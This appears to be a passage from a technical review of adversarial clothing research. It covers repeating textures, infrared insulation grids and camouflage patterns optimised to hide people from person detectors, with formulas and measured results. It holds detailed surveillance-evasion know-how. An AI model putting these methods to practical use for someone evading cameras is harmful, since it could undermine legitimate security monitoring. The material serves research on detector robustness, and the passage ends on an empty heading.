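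They freeze the generator and optimize a latent unit of 4 by 4 cells. With 128 numbers per cell, this makes 2,048 numbers. Each step takes a wrapped crop of 9 by 9 cells:

z(a, b) = z_unit((i + a) mod 4, (j + b) mod 4), for a and b from 0 to 8

A crop that starts at row 3 uses rows 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The generator turns the crop into an image of 324 by 324 pixels, which goes onto people in the training photographs as before. The gradient of the loss then passes back through the detector and the frozen generator to the 2,048 latent numbers. Hu and colleagues drop the mutual-information term at this stage because they now want one strong pattern rather than variety.

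The generator produces the image for the cloth from a large latent grid tiled with copies of the finished unit. Away from the borders, identical latent surroundings give identical pixels, so the image repeats every four cells, or about every 144 pixels at 36 pixels per cell. The joins are smooth because the pixels near a join depend on latent cells on both sides. Jetchev and colleagues had described a similar way to make a seamless tile. They extend the latent grid by four rows and four columns that copy the first four, run the generator, and trim a strip two cells wide from each side of the image.

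The repeat is small compared with an ordinary patch. If the 324 pixels correspond to the usual patch size of 37 cm, the pattern repeats about every 16 cm, so several complete copies would fit across the front of a shirt.

### What the smaller search gains and loses

The pixel version and the latent version use the same wrapping rule, but the searches differ greatly in size.

| | Pixel version | Latent version |
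|---|---|---|
| Unit | 300 × 300 pixels | 4 × 4 cells |
| Numbers to optimize | 270,000 | 2,048 |
| Possible offsets | 90,000 | 16 |
| Crop | 150 × 150 pixels | 9 × 9 cells, giving 324 × 324 pixels |
| Width of crop in units | 0.5 | 2.25 |

The latent version has about 130 times fewer numbers to set, and each step gives more information about them. In the pixel version, a crop covers only a quarter of the unit and gives no information about the rest. In the latent version, every crop contains every cell at least four times, so each step can improve the whole unit. The optimizer can also return to each of the 16 latent offsets many times. The pixel version has 90,000 offsets, and although crops that start one pixel apart are almost identical, there is still much more to cover.

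When Hu and colleagues used ordinary random crops, a patch 900 pixels wide worked much worse than one 300 pixels wide. They attributed this to the difficulty of optimizing a large patch. The larger patch has 2.43 million numbers, and each crop covers less than 3% of it.

Sixteen offsets seem to be enough to avoid weak spots in the texture. The optimizer tests crops only at steps of one whole cell, but cells are 36 pixels across, so any other crop is at most 18 pixels from a tested one in each direction, or about 6% of the crop's width. The finished texture also did not lose effectiveness when Hu and colleagues shifted the crop gradually.

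The more serious risk is that the generator cannot produce the best pattern. Stage two can only choose among images that the frozen network can make, and 2,048 numbers cannot describe every possible unit. In *Eigenpatches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of a similar restriction. They optimized 375 patches against the detector YOLOv7 and used principal component analysis to find a few basic images whose weighted sums come close to the originals. The original patches lowered the detector's mean average precision from 0.73 to 0.46. Patches rebuilt from 8 basic images lowered it to 0.58, which kept over half of the effect, and patches rebuilt from 256 lowered it to 0.51, still short of the full effect.

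*Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, found that compressing the patches with neural networks, a more flexible method than using 64 basic images, did not help. The two networks tested each reduced a patch to two numbers. The detector's mean average precision, which is lower when the attack is stronger, was 0.57 with the original patches, 0.70 with the basic images, and 0.73 and 0.72 with the networks.

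TC-EGA should lose less attack strength than these experiments suggest, because Hu and colleagues trained their generator on the attack itself and then searched its outputs for a strong pattern. Bayer and colleagues tried to copy existing patches, and a copy can look close to the original while missing details that affect the detector. The 2023 study also suggests optimizing the rebuilt patches further. Hu and colleagues do not describe such a step, but it could work for TC-EGA too. After stage two, the optimizer could continue on the pixels of the finished unit, still with toroidal crops, and any improvement would show how much the generator had limited the pattern.

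In their digital tests, the full method lowered average precision to 0.362, compared with 0.664 for the pixel version. The two versions also differ in how much of the unit each crop shows (last row of the table), so the smaller search may not be the only reason for the gap. Each crop in the pixel version shows only a quarter of the unit, so every quarter has to be effective without the rest. The latent version has an easier requirement because each crop shows more than two repeats in both directions. A fairer comparison would use the same 150-pixel crops with a pixel unit about 67 pixels wide, which would match the latent version's ratio of crop to unit and leave only about 13,500 numbers to optimize.

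The same ratio limits the claim that any part of the cloth is adversarial. Stage two tests many positions of a patch-sized window but never a window smaller than one unit. If a bag or a folded arm hides all but a narrow strip of the pattern, the strip may still work, but stage two does not optimize for it.

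## AdvTexture garments: what the repeat costs and where it works

Hu and colleagues named their repeating texture AdvTexture and tested it on photographs and on real clothes. Their tests were the first to measure both the drawbacks and the benefits of repeating a texture. The scores are out of date, because the four detectors the team attacked came out between 2015 and 2018, and Wang and colleagues already test clothes against YOLOv13 and YOLO26. The results are still useful for seeing which views, garments and distances make this kind of cloth less effective.

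### The cost on photographs

For the digital test, Hu and colleagues pasted crops of each pattern onto the people in 288 photographs and measured YOLOv2's AP. They also tested partial versions of their method to find out which parts mattered.

| Pattern | Does it repeat? | AP of YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours | Yes | 0.963 |
| 900-pixel patch, ordinary crops | No | 0.855 |
| 300-pixel unit, toroidal crops | Yes | 0.664 |
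| 300-pixel patch, ordinary crops | No | 0.606 |
| Generator with random input | No | 0.470 |
| Full method | Yes | 0.362 |
| Thys patch, always seen whole | No | 0.352 |

The last two rows give the most obvious estimate of how much effectiveness the texture loses by repeating. The texture works from any crop, yet it is only 0.010 behind a patch that the detector always sees whole. That gap is too small to mean much, because two versions of the same patch differ by more. When Hu and colleagues remade the Thys patch from its published code, the copy got an AP of 0.378, slightly worse than the texture.

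But the two patterns come from different procedures. Thys and colleagues adjusted pixels directly and lowered the highest score in the image. Hu and colleagues used a generator, lowered the average score and added cloth-like warps. If Hu and colleagues' procedure is better, it might also produce a single patch with an AP well below 0.352, and repeating the pattern would then raise AP by more than 0.010. They did not report such a patch.

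The two 300-pixel rows give a better-controlled comparison. In both, the optimizer adjusts the pixels of a square of the same size using 150-pixel crops, but in one the crops wrap round the edges. Wrapping raises AP from 0.606 to 0.664, which loses about 16% of the reduction in AP relative to random colours.

This comparison is also flawed because ordinary crops show the middle of the patch far more often than its edges, in both training and testing, so the patch without a wrap gets an easier test. Hu and colleagues also give only one value per method. The difference of 0.058 is about twice the difference between the two copies of the Thys patch, so some of it could be chance.

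Both 300-pixel patterns have to work when cropped, so the 0.058 difference reflects only the effectiveness lost by making opposite edges join. Making a pattern work when cropped may reduce its effectiveness much more. The whole Thys patch scored 0.352 and the cropped 300-pixel patch 0.606, a gap more than four times as large, though differences in procedure could again explain part of it.

A 300-pixel patch is also too small to cover a garment. If the 150-pixel crop represents the usual 37 cm patch, the 300-pixel patch is 74 cm wide, enough for the front of a shirt but not for a chest 1 metre round. The 900-pixel patch would be 2.2 metres wide and could wrap all the way round, but its AP of 0.855 is close to that of random colours. For an optimizer that works on pixels, repeating a small unit is therefore a better way to cover a whole garment than optimizing one huge patch.

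The generator recovers most of the lost strength. With random input, it produces cloth that never repeats, at an AP of 0.470. Searching for one good unit and repeating it lowers AP to 0.362. This drop may come from the search rather than the repetition, since the search selects a good pattern and random input gives an average one. Running the same search on a grid that does not repeat would separate the two effects.

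The generator's advantage may also depend on the detector. In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues found that plain toroidal cropping was more effective than the full method against YOLOv5, and used it for their clothes.

### Three people turning in a circle

Hu and colleagues filmed the clothes in the same way as the tiled shirts. Three people turned in front of the camera indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. The camera stood 1.38 metres above the ground, at about the wearers' chest height. The tests did not cover views from above, which are usual for surveillance cameras.

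At 32 frames per turn, the frames are about 11 degrees apart. Each point on the curve of results by angle is therefore based on about six images, one for each person in each place, which is enough to show a large drop but not a small one.

Over the full turn, the T-shirt made for YOLOv2 had an mASR of 0.743, compared with 0.087 for random colours. It reached about 1.0 when the wearer faced towards or directly away from the camera. It beat the single and tiled patches at almost every angle. The tiled patches are the fairer comparison because they also cover the garment, and they mostly stayed below 0.5. Printed area therefore does not explain the whole gain, and optimizing the unit for repetition seems to have helped a good deal.

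On the same films, the gap between the texture and the other patterns is even wider in AP. Hu and colleagues report 0.359 for the texture and between 0.952 and 1.000 for every other pattern, including the tiled patches that had a clear effect on mASR. The two measures differ because AP depends on how the boxes rank by confidence. If a tiled patch lowers the confidence of the wearer's box from 0.9 to 0.3, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses the wearer. But if nothing else in the film looks like a person, the box still ranks above any false ones and AP stays near 1. For AP to fall to 0.359, the detector must often fail to draw an acceptable box at any confidence, or rank false boxes above correct ones.

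The value is almost the same as the 0.362 from the photographs, probably by coincidence. The photograph test used a flat crop pasted onto strangers, while this one used video of a whole shirt from every side.

### The weak side view

The T-shirt worked less well near 90 and 270 degrees, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the small area of cloth visible to the camera from the side. The overall score was 0.743, so if half the frames in a turn scored 1.0, the other half must have averaged about 0.49.

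That is plausible, because a chest is wider than it is deep and a bare forearm can hang in front of the print. The optimization may add to the problem, since it pasted crops flat without simulating how a pattern narrows on the curved side of a body.

If area is the main cause, clothes that cover more of the side should evade detection better from that angle. Cheng and colleagues filmed a patterned shirt and trousers made with toroidal cropping. In that test, which used a different detector and different distances, the average success rate against YOLOv5 was higher from the side (about 46%) than from the front and back (about 37%).

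### Shirt, skirt and dress

AdvTexture's success against YOLOv2 varied widely by garment. The dress had an mASR of 0.893, the T-shirt 0.771 and the skirt 0.287, while random colours had 0.092.

Hu and colleagues again explain the differences by area, which makes sense for the dress but is less clear for the skirt. Depending on its length, a skirt can show nearly as much cloth as a T-shirt, but it leaves the head, shoulders and chest looking ordinary. The Thys patch usually failed when it was away from the centre of the body, so the skirt's low position may matter as much as its size. Testing a short patterned top with the same area as the skirt would help separate the two explanations.

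The T-shirt scored 0.771 here but 0.743 elsewhere in the results, probably because the garment comparison uses only the indoor frames. The shirt scored 0.771 indoors and 0.714 outdoors, which average 0.743. The scores for random colours also differ slightly between the two sets of results (0.092 and 0.087). If the comparison does use only indoor frames, the skirt and dress scores come from 96 frames each, and it is unclear how well either garment works outdoors.

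### Distance and the size of the repeat

Hu and colleagues filmed the YOLOv2 T-shirt again at seven distances, with 192 frames for each. The mASR peaked at 0.791 at 1.6 metres and fell to 0.257 at 7 metres. Even the lower figure may overstate the shirt's effect, because they give no score for random colours at 7 metres and YOLOv2 may miss some ordinary people at that range.

A rough calculation shows how much detail the pattern loses with distance. Suppose a wearer 1.6 metres from the camera fills the full 416-pixel height of the detector's input, and each repeating unit is 16 cm wide on the cloth. Each unit is then about 38 pixels wide, slightly more than one cell of YOLOv2's grid. At 7 metres, the wearer is 95 pixels tall and each unit is 9 pixels wide, which leaves room for only its coarsest shapes.

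Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the loss of effectiveness at long range to how researchers simulate distance. Most attacks only shrink the pattern digitally, which leaves out haze, camera blur and the camera's image processing. The team also found that an effective pattern needs different coarse shapes at short and long range.

Repetition may make the pattern less effective at a distance. A pattern that repeats every 16 cm cannot contain any shape broader than 16 cm, and once the camera can no longer resolve the repeating unit, the cloth looks like a flat tint. A single large patch can have broader shapes that remain visible from further away. A larger unit could too, but fewer complete copies would fit into each view. Hu and colleagues did not compare units of different sizes at a distance, so how much repetition reduces the effect is unknown.

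### Other detectors

Hu and colleagues also made a texture and a T-shirt for each of three other detectors. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN by outlining each object as well as drawing a box around it.

| Detector | AP on photographs | mASR indoors | mASR outdoors | mASR, both | mASR, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.362 | 0.771 | 0.714 | 0.743 | 0.087 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.511 | 0.764 | 0.638 | 0.701 | 0.000 |
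| Faster R-CNN | 0.419 | 0.912 | 0.948 | 0.930 | 0.000 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.492 | 0.832 | 0.878 | 0.855 | 0.000 |

The attack was strongest against YOLOv2 in photographs, but in video it was stronger against both R-CNN detectors than against YOLOv2. So a texture's AP in the digital test poorly predicts how the finished shirt will rank. The R-CNN scores also need some caution because they count a person as missed when the detector draws only a small box on the print. Cheng and colleagues note that textures of this kind have contained human-like shapes, which a detector can draw boxes around. With a looser overlap rule, a rendered AdvTexture outfit lost most of its success against Faster R-CNN.

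The YOLOv3 result needs a larger qualification because Hu and colleagues shrank the filmed frames by half before running the detector. YOLOv3 has three branches that detect people of different sizes. In the training photographs, the middle branch produced 62.8% of the boxes, so the optimization mostly targeted that branch. The people on film stood close to the camera and were too large for the middle branch, and halving the frames brought them back into its range.

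Someone running a real camera would have no reason to do this. The 0.701 score therefore shows that the shirt can defeat YOLOv3 when the wearer appears at a suitable size, but there is no score for full-size frames. Training on more people close to the camera might fix the problem.

### Transfer between detectors

A wearer often won't know which detector a camera uses, so Hu and colleagues tested each of the four shirts against all four detectors and two more, RetinaNet and Cascade Mask R-CNN. Each score is an mASR over 192 frames.

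| Detector attacked | YOLOv2 shirt | YOLOv3 shirt | Faster R-CNN shirt | Mask R-CNN shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.743 | 0.518 | 0.617 | 0.547 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.526 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.930 | 0.873 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| RetinaNet | 0.182 | 0.453 | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.695 | 0.575 |

The YOLO shirts had almost no effect on the three R-CNN detectors, but the R-CNN shirts did much better against the YOLO detectors. The shirt made for Faster R-CNN averaged 0.66 over the five detectors it was not made for, compared with 0.14 for the YOLOv2 shirt. The Faster R-CNN shirt was therefore the best choice when the detector was unknown, although it was weak against YOLOv3.

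Hu and colleagues describe the transfer as "not very good" and suggest optimizing one texture against several detectors at once. Repetition is probably not the main cause of the poor transfer. Xu and colleagues' T-shirts, which used single patches, also transferred poorly, and all four of these textures repeat but vary widely in how well they transfer.

### Where the tailor cuts

The tests give some evidence that a tailor can cut this cloth anywhere. The T-shirt, skirt and dress all came from cloth with the same repeating pattern, and nobody had to design a separate layout for each. The front and back of the T-shirt were both highly effective, even though they probably began at different points in the repeat.

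But Hu and colleagues did not vary the position of the cut systematically. They apparently filmed only one T-shirt per texture, and the skirt and dress differ from the T-shirt in size and position on the body as well as in how the tailor cut them. The best evidence on position is still the digital experiment, in which the texture stayed effective as the crop shifted. A direct test would use several T-shirts of the same size, each cut from a different place on the cloth, and perhaps one with the cloth turned sideways, since the optimization did not include rotation.

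The size of the print relative to the wearer may matter more than where the cloth is cut. Cheng and colleagues scaled their tiled pattern to match its size on people during optimization before marking out the pieces for the shirt and trousers. Cloth from a roll has one fixed scale, so the repeating unit would be about 1.6 times as large relative to the body on a child 1.1 metres tall as on an adult of 1.75 metres. All three people in the 2022 tests were adults.

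## Infrared clothing built from a repeating black-and-white grid

A thermal camera records heat rather than colour, so printed ink has almost no effect on its image. Cloth can still show a pattern if some areas let body heat through and others hold it back. The warm areas look white in the image and the insulated areas black. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) used these black and white areas to make a repeating texture for a shirt, which they called a "QR code" pattern because it looks like one. Four of them had also worked on AdvTexture, which uses a similar method.

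### From a small grid to a simulated garment

The unit is a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each of which is either insulated or not. To imitate the path from flat cloth to a worn garment, Zhu, Hu and colleagues put the unit through the same steps throughout the optimization:

1. Tile the unit five times in each direction, which gives a sheet of 100 by 100 cells.
2. Cut out a piece between 10 and 30 cells across, at a random position.
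3. Bend the piece with a TPS warp, as a body and its movements would.
4. Vary its appearance at random, as in EoT.
5. Paste it onto people in thermal images and run the detector, YOLOv3.

Cutting pieces from a tiled sheet has the same effect as toroidal cropping because the pieces can cross the joins between copies. If the pieces are square and all sizes and positions are equally likely, about 94% of them cross at least one join.

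The range of sizes matters more, because a square piece 10 cells wide shows only a quarter of the infrared unit, whereas every view in AdvTexture's final optimization showed the whole unit. The infrared grid therefore had to work even when most of the unit was out of view, which is closer to what happens when an arm or a bag covers part of the shirt.

### Gradient descent with only two values

Gradient descent makes small adjustments, but a cell can't be slightly insulated. Zhu, Hu and colleagues dealt with this by using Gumbel-softmax, a technique that Jang, Gu and Poole published in 2017. Instead of a fixed value, each cell has a probability p of being black, and the optimizer adjusts p. At each step, random noise decides how black the cell is this time:

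y = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/τ)), with d = log p + g₁ − log(1 − p) − g₂

Here y is 1 for black and 0 for white. The noise values g₁ and g₂ each equal −log(−log u), where u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The temperature τ controls how close y comes to 0 or 1. The infrared grid used τ = 0.1.

For a cell with p = 0.6, noise values of 0.37 and 0.09 give a d of about 0.68 and a y of 0.999, so the cell is black. If the noise values are 0.09 and 1.03, d is about −0.54 and y is 0.005, so it is white. The probability of black is exactly 60% on each draw. Because y changes smoothly with p, backpropagation can show whether a higher p would have lowered the detector's confidence.

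With τ = 1, the first draw would have given y = 0.66, a grey that no cell on the real shirt could have. The low temperature avoids this, but when one option is well ahead, a small change in p hardly affects y, so the cell gets almost no gradient. Most of the useful information comes from draws in which the two options are close. For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.1, only about one draw in ten leaves the cell between 10% and 90% black. At the end, each cell takes whichever value is more likely.

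The loss also includes a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the insulated area. This pushes p down in every cell, so a cell tends to stay insulated only if insulating it lowers the detector's confidence by more than the penalty. A larger λ saves material but may weaken the attack.

More insulation doesn't always help. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, tested this in a later design by the same group, with separate insulating squares instead of a grid. In simulation, the attack success rate (ASR) against the newer detector YOLOv9 rose from 50% with 12 squares to 86% with 36, then fell to 84% with 60.

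### How much comes from having any grid at all

The 2022 tests included a random grid and a covering with no grid, which was a blank pattern in simulation and a fully insulated garment in the physical tests.

| Pattern | Drop in YOLOv3's AP, simulation | Drop in YOLOv3's AP, real clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized grid | 87.7% | 64.6% |
| Random grid | 57.9% | 28.3% |
| No grid | 30.1% | 22.8% |
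| Ordinary clothing | not applicable | 4.0% |

In simulation, a random grid gets about two-thirds of the optimized grid's effect, so the optimization contributes far less than the 87.7% alone would suggest. With printed textures, by contrast, a repeating pattern of random colours hardly lowered AP.

Optimizing the grid matters more on real clothing than in simulation. The random grid adds only 5.5 points to the drop from full insulation, and optimizing it adds another 36.3. All the patterns were weaker on real clothing, but the random grid lost about half of its effect and the optimized grid about a quarter. The optimized grid may have held up better because it was trained on warped and varied pieces.

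Random black squares may hide people simply because a detector trained on ordinary thermal images has seen few people covered in cold blocks. When Zhu, Huang and colleagues retrained YOLOv9 with randomly placed black squares in a tenth of the images, the attack success rate of their optimized design fell only from 86% to 77%. Unfamiliarity therefore explains little of the optimized layout's effect, at least with that much retraining, but it could still explain most of a random layout's effect.

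The amount of covering also matters. In *HOTCOLD Block*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared random and optimized arrangements of plain warm or cold blocks in simulation, using the detector YOLOv5. With four blocks, each no wider than 8% of the person's height, random placement had an ASR of about 5% and the optimized arrangement 25%. With seven blocks, each up to 16%, random placement reached 65% and the optimized arrangement 90%. Large blocks can therefore hide many people without any optimization, although the arrangement still makes a clear difference. To show what optimization adds, a test of infrared clothing needs a random control with the same insulated area.

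### How large the unit should be

Zhu, Hu and colleagues also varied the size of the unit in simulation. AP fell by 64.9% when the unit was 10 cells wide, 87.7% at 20 cells and 83.4% at 50.

It makes sense that 10 cells per side is too few. Repeating a 10-cell unit twice in each direction makes a valid 20-cell unit, so the best 20-cell pattern can't be worse than the best 10-cell pattern on the same test. The larger unit has 400 cells to set instead of 100, and here that extra freedom improved the result by nearly 23 points.

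The 50-cell result is a better test of whether repetition weakens the attack. If the pieces pasted onto people were still at most 30 cells across, none was wide enough to show any part of a 50-cell unit twice. The 50-cell unit still did slightly worse than the 20-cell unit, so there is no sign here that repeating every 20 cells weakened the attack.

This doesn't prove that repetition has no effect on performance. A unit 50 cells wide has 2,500 cells, and a square piece shows at most 36% of them at a time, so the optimizer gets less information about each cell per step. Hu and colleagues had the same difficulty with their 900-pixel patch. A longer or better search might find a 50-cell pattern that beats 87.7%. The 4-point gap could also be due to chance if each size was run only once.

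### The shirt, and what later designs kept

To make the real shirt, the team attached pieces of insulating material to the outside of the clothing in the grid pattern. The shirt fooled the detector from different angles, which was rare at the time. Tiliwalidi, Hu and Shi (2024) list seven earlier infrared attacks in *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid*, and credit only the "QR code" shirt with working from many directions.

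It was less successful as clothing. Zhu, Huang and colleagues write that the material on the outside "looks strange" and that the garment took seven people 15 days to make. Wei, Wang and colleagues call it attention-grabbing. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches With Learnable Shapes and Locations*, consider it stealthier than an earlier board of light bulbs but hard to turn from a digital design into a real garment. A repeating pattern is supposed to make tailoring easy, but that advantage is mostly lost if someone has to attach the cells by hand.

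The clothing's looks were easy to fix, since a thermal pattern doesn't have to be visible. Body heat reveals it just as well from the inside of the cloth. AdvGrid, by Tiliwalidi and colleagues, is a grid of 8 by 8 cells, each either cold or empty, repeated around the inside of the clothing. They assumed no access to the detector's gradients, so they chose the cells with a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates candidate grids and keeps the better ones. The search scores a single grid on a person, and the cropping and warping come afterwards, so AdvGrid is closer to a tiled patch than to a texture optimized for repetition.

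The clothing still worked from all directions. In filmed tests against YOLOv3 at 6 to 11 metres, its average attack success rate (ASR) was about 92%. Averaged over the six distances, the ASR ranged from about 83% at the weakest of the 12 viewing directions to nearly 100% at the strongest. Results for individual combinations of distance and direction varied more, with a low of 49%. The paper compares these results with other attacks, but not with other arrangements of cold squares, so it doesn't show how much the chosen grid matters. A control with random grids would be useful, given how well they did in the 2022 simulation. In the digital tests, AdvGrid had an ASR of 80% against YOLOv3 but only 6% against DETR, a transformer-based detector.

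Zhu, Huang and colleagues also moved the insulation inside but dropped the repeating pattern. They optimized the position and angle of each of 36 squares on a three-dimensional model of a person in a coat, with 12 on the front, 12 on the back and 6 on each side. In filmed tests, the coat had an ASR of 80% indoors and 77% outdoors, compared with 27% and 23% for randomly placed squares. At 5 metres, the ASR stayed above 77% at every angle tested and was lowest from the side.

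A garment can therefore work from every side without a repeating pattern, as long as the optimization covers every side. The coat allows less freedom in manufacturing, however, because each square belongs in a particular place, much as in a placement print, and the optimization allowed for random shifts of only half a centimetre. The layout is also less effective when the wearer hides part of it. Crossing the arms while standing cut the ASR from 81% to 61%. A repeating grid might lose less, since other copies of the hidden cells would remain in view, but confirming this would require testing both garments in the same pose.

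Both kinds of pattern are less constant than ink. Zhu, Huang and colleagues report that above about 30 °C, the insulated squares come close to body temperature and the pattern fades from the infrared image.

### Clothing for combined cameras in 2026

Some systems use a visible-light camera and a thermal camera together, so a wearer has to defeat both. A printed texture or a hidden grid works against only one of them. Two papers at CVPR 2026, a major computer vision conference, address this problem, but neither keeps the repeating pattern.

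In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cover a shirt and trousers with small square cells. Each cell is either printed fabric, which can have any colour and lets body heat show, or thin metal film, which has a fixed colour and looks different to the thermal camera. The method optimizes the pattern on a three-dimensional model of the outfit and has no tiling step, so it produces a placement print for the whole outfit.

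Each cell is again either film or fabric, but now the material affects the colours too. A cell that is half film and half fabric gets a blended colour that can't exist on the garment, and the optimizer may come to depend on it. At each step, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues therefore fix the material in a new random 70% of the cells and adjust only their colours. In the other cells, they fix the colours and adjust the material. Over many steps, each cell gets both kinds of adjustment.

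They compared the new method with Gumbel-softmax on five detectors. Three of these combine the two images at an early, middle or late stage, and the other two use only one image each. In simulation, the average ASR was 99.6% with the new method, 56.6% with Gumbel-softmax and 65.8% with plain continuous optimization rounded at the end. This gives little reason to doubt the 2022 grid, whose cells had no colours to adjust at the same time, but it would be interesting to optimize that grid again with a newer method.

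On real clothes, the average ASR over the five detectors was 71.0%, compared with 14.2% for both a random pattern in the same materials and ordinary clothing. The random grid therefore had no effect here, so its large effect in the 2022 simulation does not hold for thermal cameras in general. The cells were only 2.5 cm wide and the camera stood up to 15 metres away, so a random mixture may blur into an even grey where larger blocks would remain distinct. The newer detectors may also explain the difference.

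The other design uses a single patch again. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on a heating layer. The heat turns a dark coating transparent and reveals a coloured patch in the centre, and the heated shape also disturbs the thermal image. The change takes about 50 seconds.

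Long and colleagues report an attack success rate above 80% in real settings, at distances of up to 30 metres for the two cameras together. The shirt works only within about 35 degrees, much like the printed T-shirt of Xu and colleagues. It looks more like ordinary clothing than any repeating texture so far, but only when it is switched off.

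## AdvCaT: camouflage that looks ordinary but does not repeat

A heat pattern can be hidden inside a garment, but a pattern for ordinary cameras has to be visible, so it can only pass unnoticed by resembling something people already wear. Hu, Chu and colleagues chose digital camouflage, which consists of small rectangular blocks in a few colours, because it has become a common print on everyday clothes. Their design, AdvCaT (adversarial camouflage texture), covers a T-shirt and trousers. Unlike AdvTexture, which four of the six authors had worked on, AdvCaT does not repeat.

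### Does repetition look odd?

Hu, Chu and colleagues say that a natural look can be hard to achieve when a pattern has to repeat. A dog's head, for example, looks natural on the front of a T-shirt but weird when repeated all over the shirt. They call AdvTexture, which repeats by design, "very conspicuous to humans".

This is doubtful as a general rule, because most printed cloth repeats. The Victorian designer William Morris's 1881 lecture *Some Hints on Pattern-Designing* lists chequers and flower-filled grids among the basic forms of recurring pattern. Pictures like the dog's head are also an established kind of print. The glossary of the textile studio Longina Phillips Designs calls playful prints of recognisable things, such as cats, stars, birds or hearts, "conversational". A shirt covered in small, well-drawn dogs would fit in easily.

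Camouflage patterns also repeat. Integrated Publishing's *MIL-DTL-44436B*, a US military cloth specification, sets the woodland pattern's repeat at 27.25 inches (69 cm) along the length of the cloth, and other patterns' repeats at 16.75 to 36 inches. TenderNed's *Camo Pattern* (2015), a Dutch tender document, gives 61 cm for a similar woodland design. The printing process helps explain this. CanadaBuys' *Specification for Cloth, Nylon Cotton, MULTICAM®, Oil and Water Repellent Treated* (2020) calls for rollers or screens, which print the same design repeatedly.

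The repeat in camouflage is so long that few people notice it. One woodland repeat is longer than a 60 cm shirt front. AdvTexture repeats about every 16 cm, if the earlier estimate of its scale is right, so any strange shape in it appears nearly four times between collar and hem. *Designing all over lace patterns* (lacethread, 2018) notes that designers can either emphasise a repeat or disguise it. Camouflage disguises its repeat, unlike a check.

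An adversarial texture could also use a long repeat. At the same scale, the pixel version of toroidal cropping repeated about every 74 cm, close to the woodland figure. It was much weaker than the full method, though repeat length was not the only difference between them. The argument therefore seems to hold for short repeats of odd-looking motifs, like AdvTexture's, but not for repetition in general. AdvTexture's colours and shapes are probably the bigger problem, since its optimization did not reward looking like real fabric.

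### Colouring the cloth with control points

AdvCaT limits the optimizer to colours and shapes that look roughly like camouflage. The designer picks a short list of colours and scatters control points over the cloth, several for each colour. Each pixel takes the colour of its nearest point, which produces a Voronoi diagram, a division of the cloth into polygons much like the clusters of blocks in digital camouflage.

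The nearest-point rule is no use for gradient descent, however. Moving a point slightly leaves most pixels exactly as they were and flips a few of them outright. Hu, Chu and colleagues therefore give each pixel x a probability for each colour:

wᵢ(x) = Σⱼ exp(−‖x − bᵢⱼ‖ / α)

pᵢ(x) = wᵢ(x) / Σₖ wₖ(x)

Here bᵢⱼ is the j-th control point of colour i, and ‖x − bᵢⱼ‖ is its distance from the pixel. The smoothing radius α controls how gradually one colour changes to another. As α approaches zero, the nearest control point alone determines the pixel's colour, and the polygons become sharp again. The method also averages the probabilities over small squares of pixels, then picks one colour per pixel with Gumbel-softmax, which the infrared grid also uses.

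Suppose a pixel is 3 units from a green point and 5 units from a brown point, with α = 2 and no other points. The weights are exp(−1.5) = 0.223 for green and exp(−2.5) = 0.082 for brown, so the probability of green is 73%. As the brown point moves 2 units closer, this probability falls smoothly to 50%, which gives the optimizer a gradient to follow.

The method adds the same kind of noise as in the infrared grid, −log(−log u), to the logarithm of each colour's probability and picks the colour with the larger total. With the brown point back at 5 units, if u is 0.4 for green and 0.8 for brown, the totals are −0.23 for green and 0.19 for brown, so the pixel comes out brown even though green was more likely. During optimization, a temperature of 0.3 makes the pixel a blend of about 80% brown and 20% green, but on the printed cloth it is plain brown.

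Instead of drawing fresh noise at every step, AdvCaT fixes part of it at the start and lets the optimizer choose the rest:

u = (1 − λ) u_fixed + λ u_trained

The paper uses λ = 0.7. If the fixed values are 0.4 and 0.8, the optimizer can set u anywhere from 0.12 to 0.82 for green and from 0.24 to 0.94 for brown, which is enough to turn the pixel green. With the same fixed values, a pixel exactly on the green point has a 98% probability of green and stays green whatever the optimizer does. So the control points set the broad shapes, and the trained noise adjusts individual pixels, mostly near the edges.

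Raising λ made the attack stronger but the pattern less like camouflage, and at λ = 1 it "looked somehow strange". The chosen value is a compromise between attack strength and resemblance to camouflage. Another term in the loss pushes control points of the same colour apart, which keeps the patches of colour from becoming too small.

The designer has more freedom with the palette, as long as it is chosen before the pattern is optimized. Hu, Chu and colleagues optimized patterns in several colour combinations, all with an ASR above 97% against Faster R-CNN in simulation. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes a simpler design with 256 control points, fixed palettes and no trained noise. On rendered people, the optimized patterns lowered the detector YOLOv10's AP to between 0.26 and 0.29, compared with 0.59 to 0.70 for random patterns in the same colours.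 Swapping in a different palette afterwards removed most of the effect. These tests were purely digital, but they show that moving the shapes around can be enough for a substantial attack if the colours are kept.

The formula allows a repeating pattern. A designer could make a seamless repeating camouflage by measuring each distance as if opposite edges of a square unit were joined, as in toroidal cropping, and reusing the same noise in every copy. Comparing this camouflage with AdvCaT at several repeat lengths would be a much cleaner test of how much repetition harms appearance and attack strength than comparing AdvCaT with AdvTexture.

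### A print for one set of garment pieces

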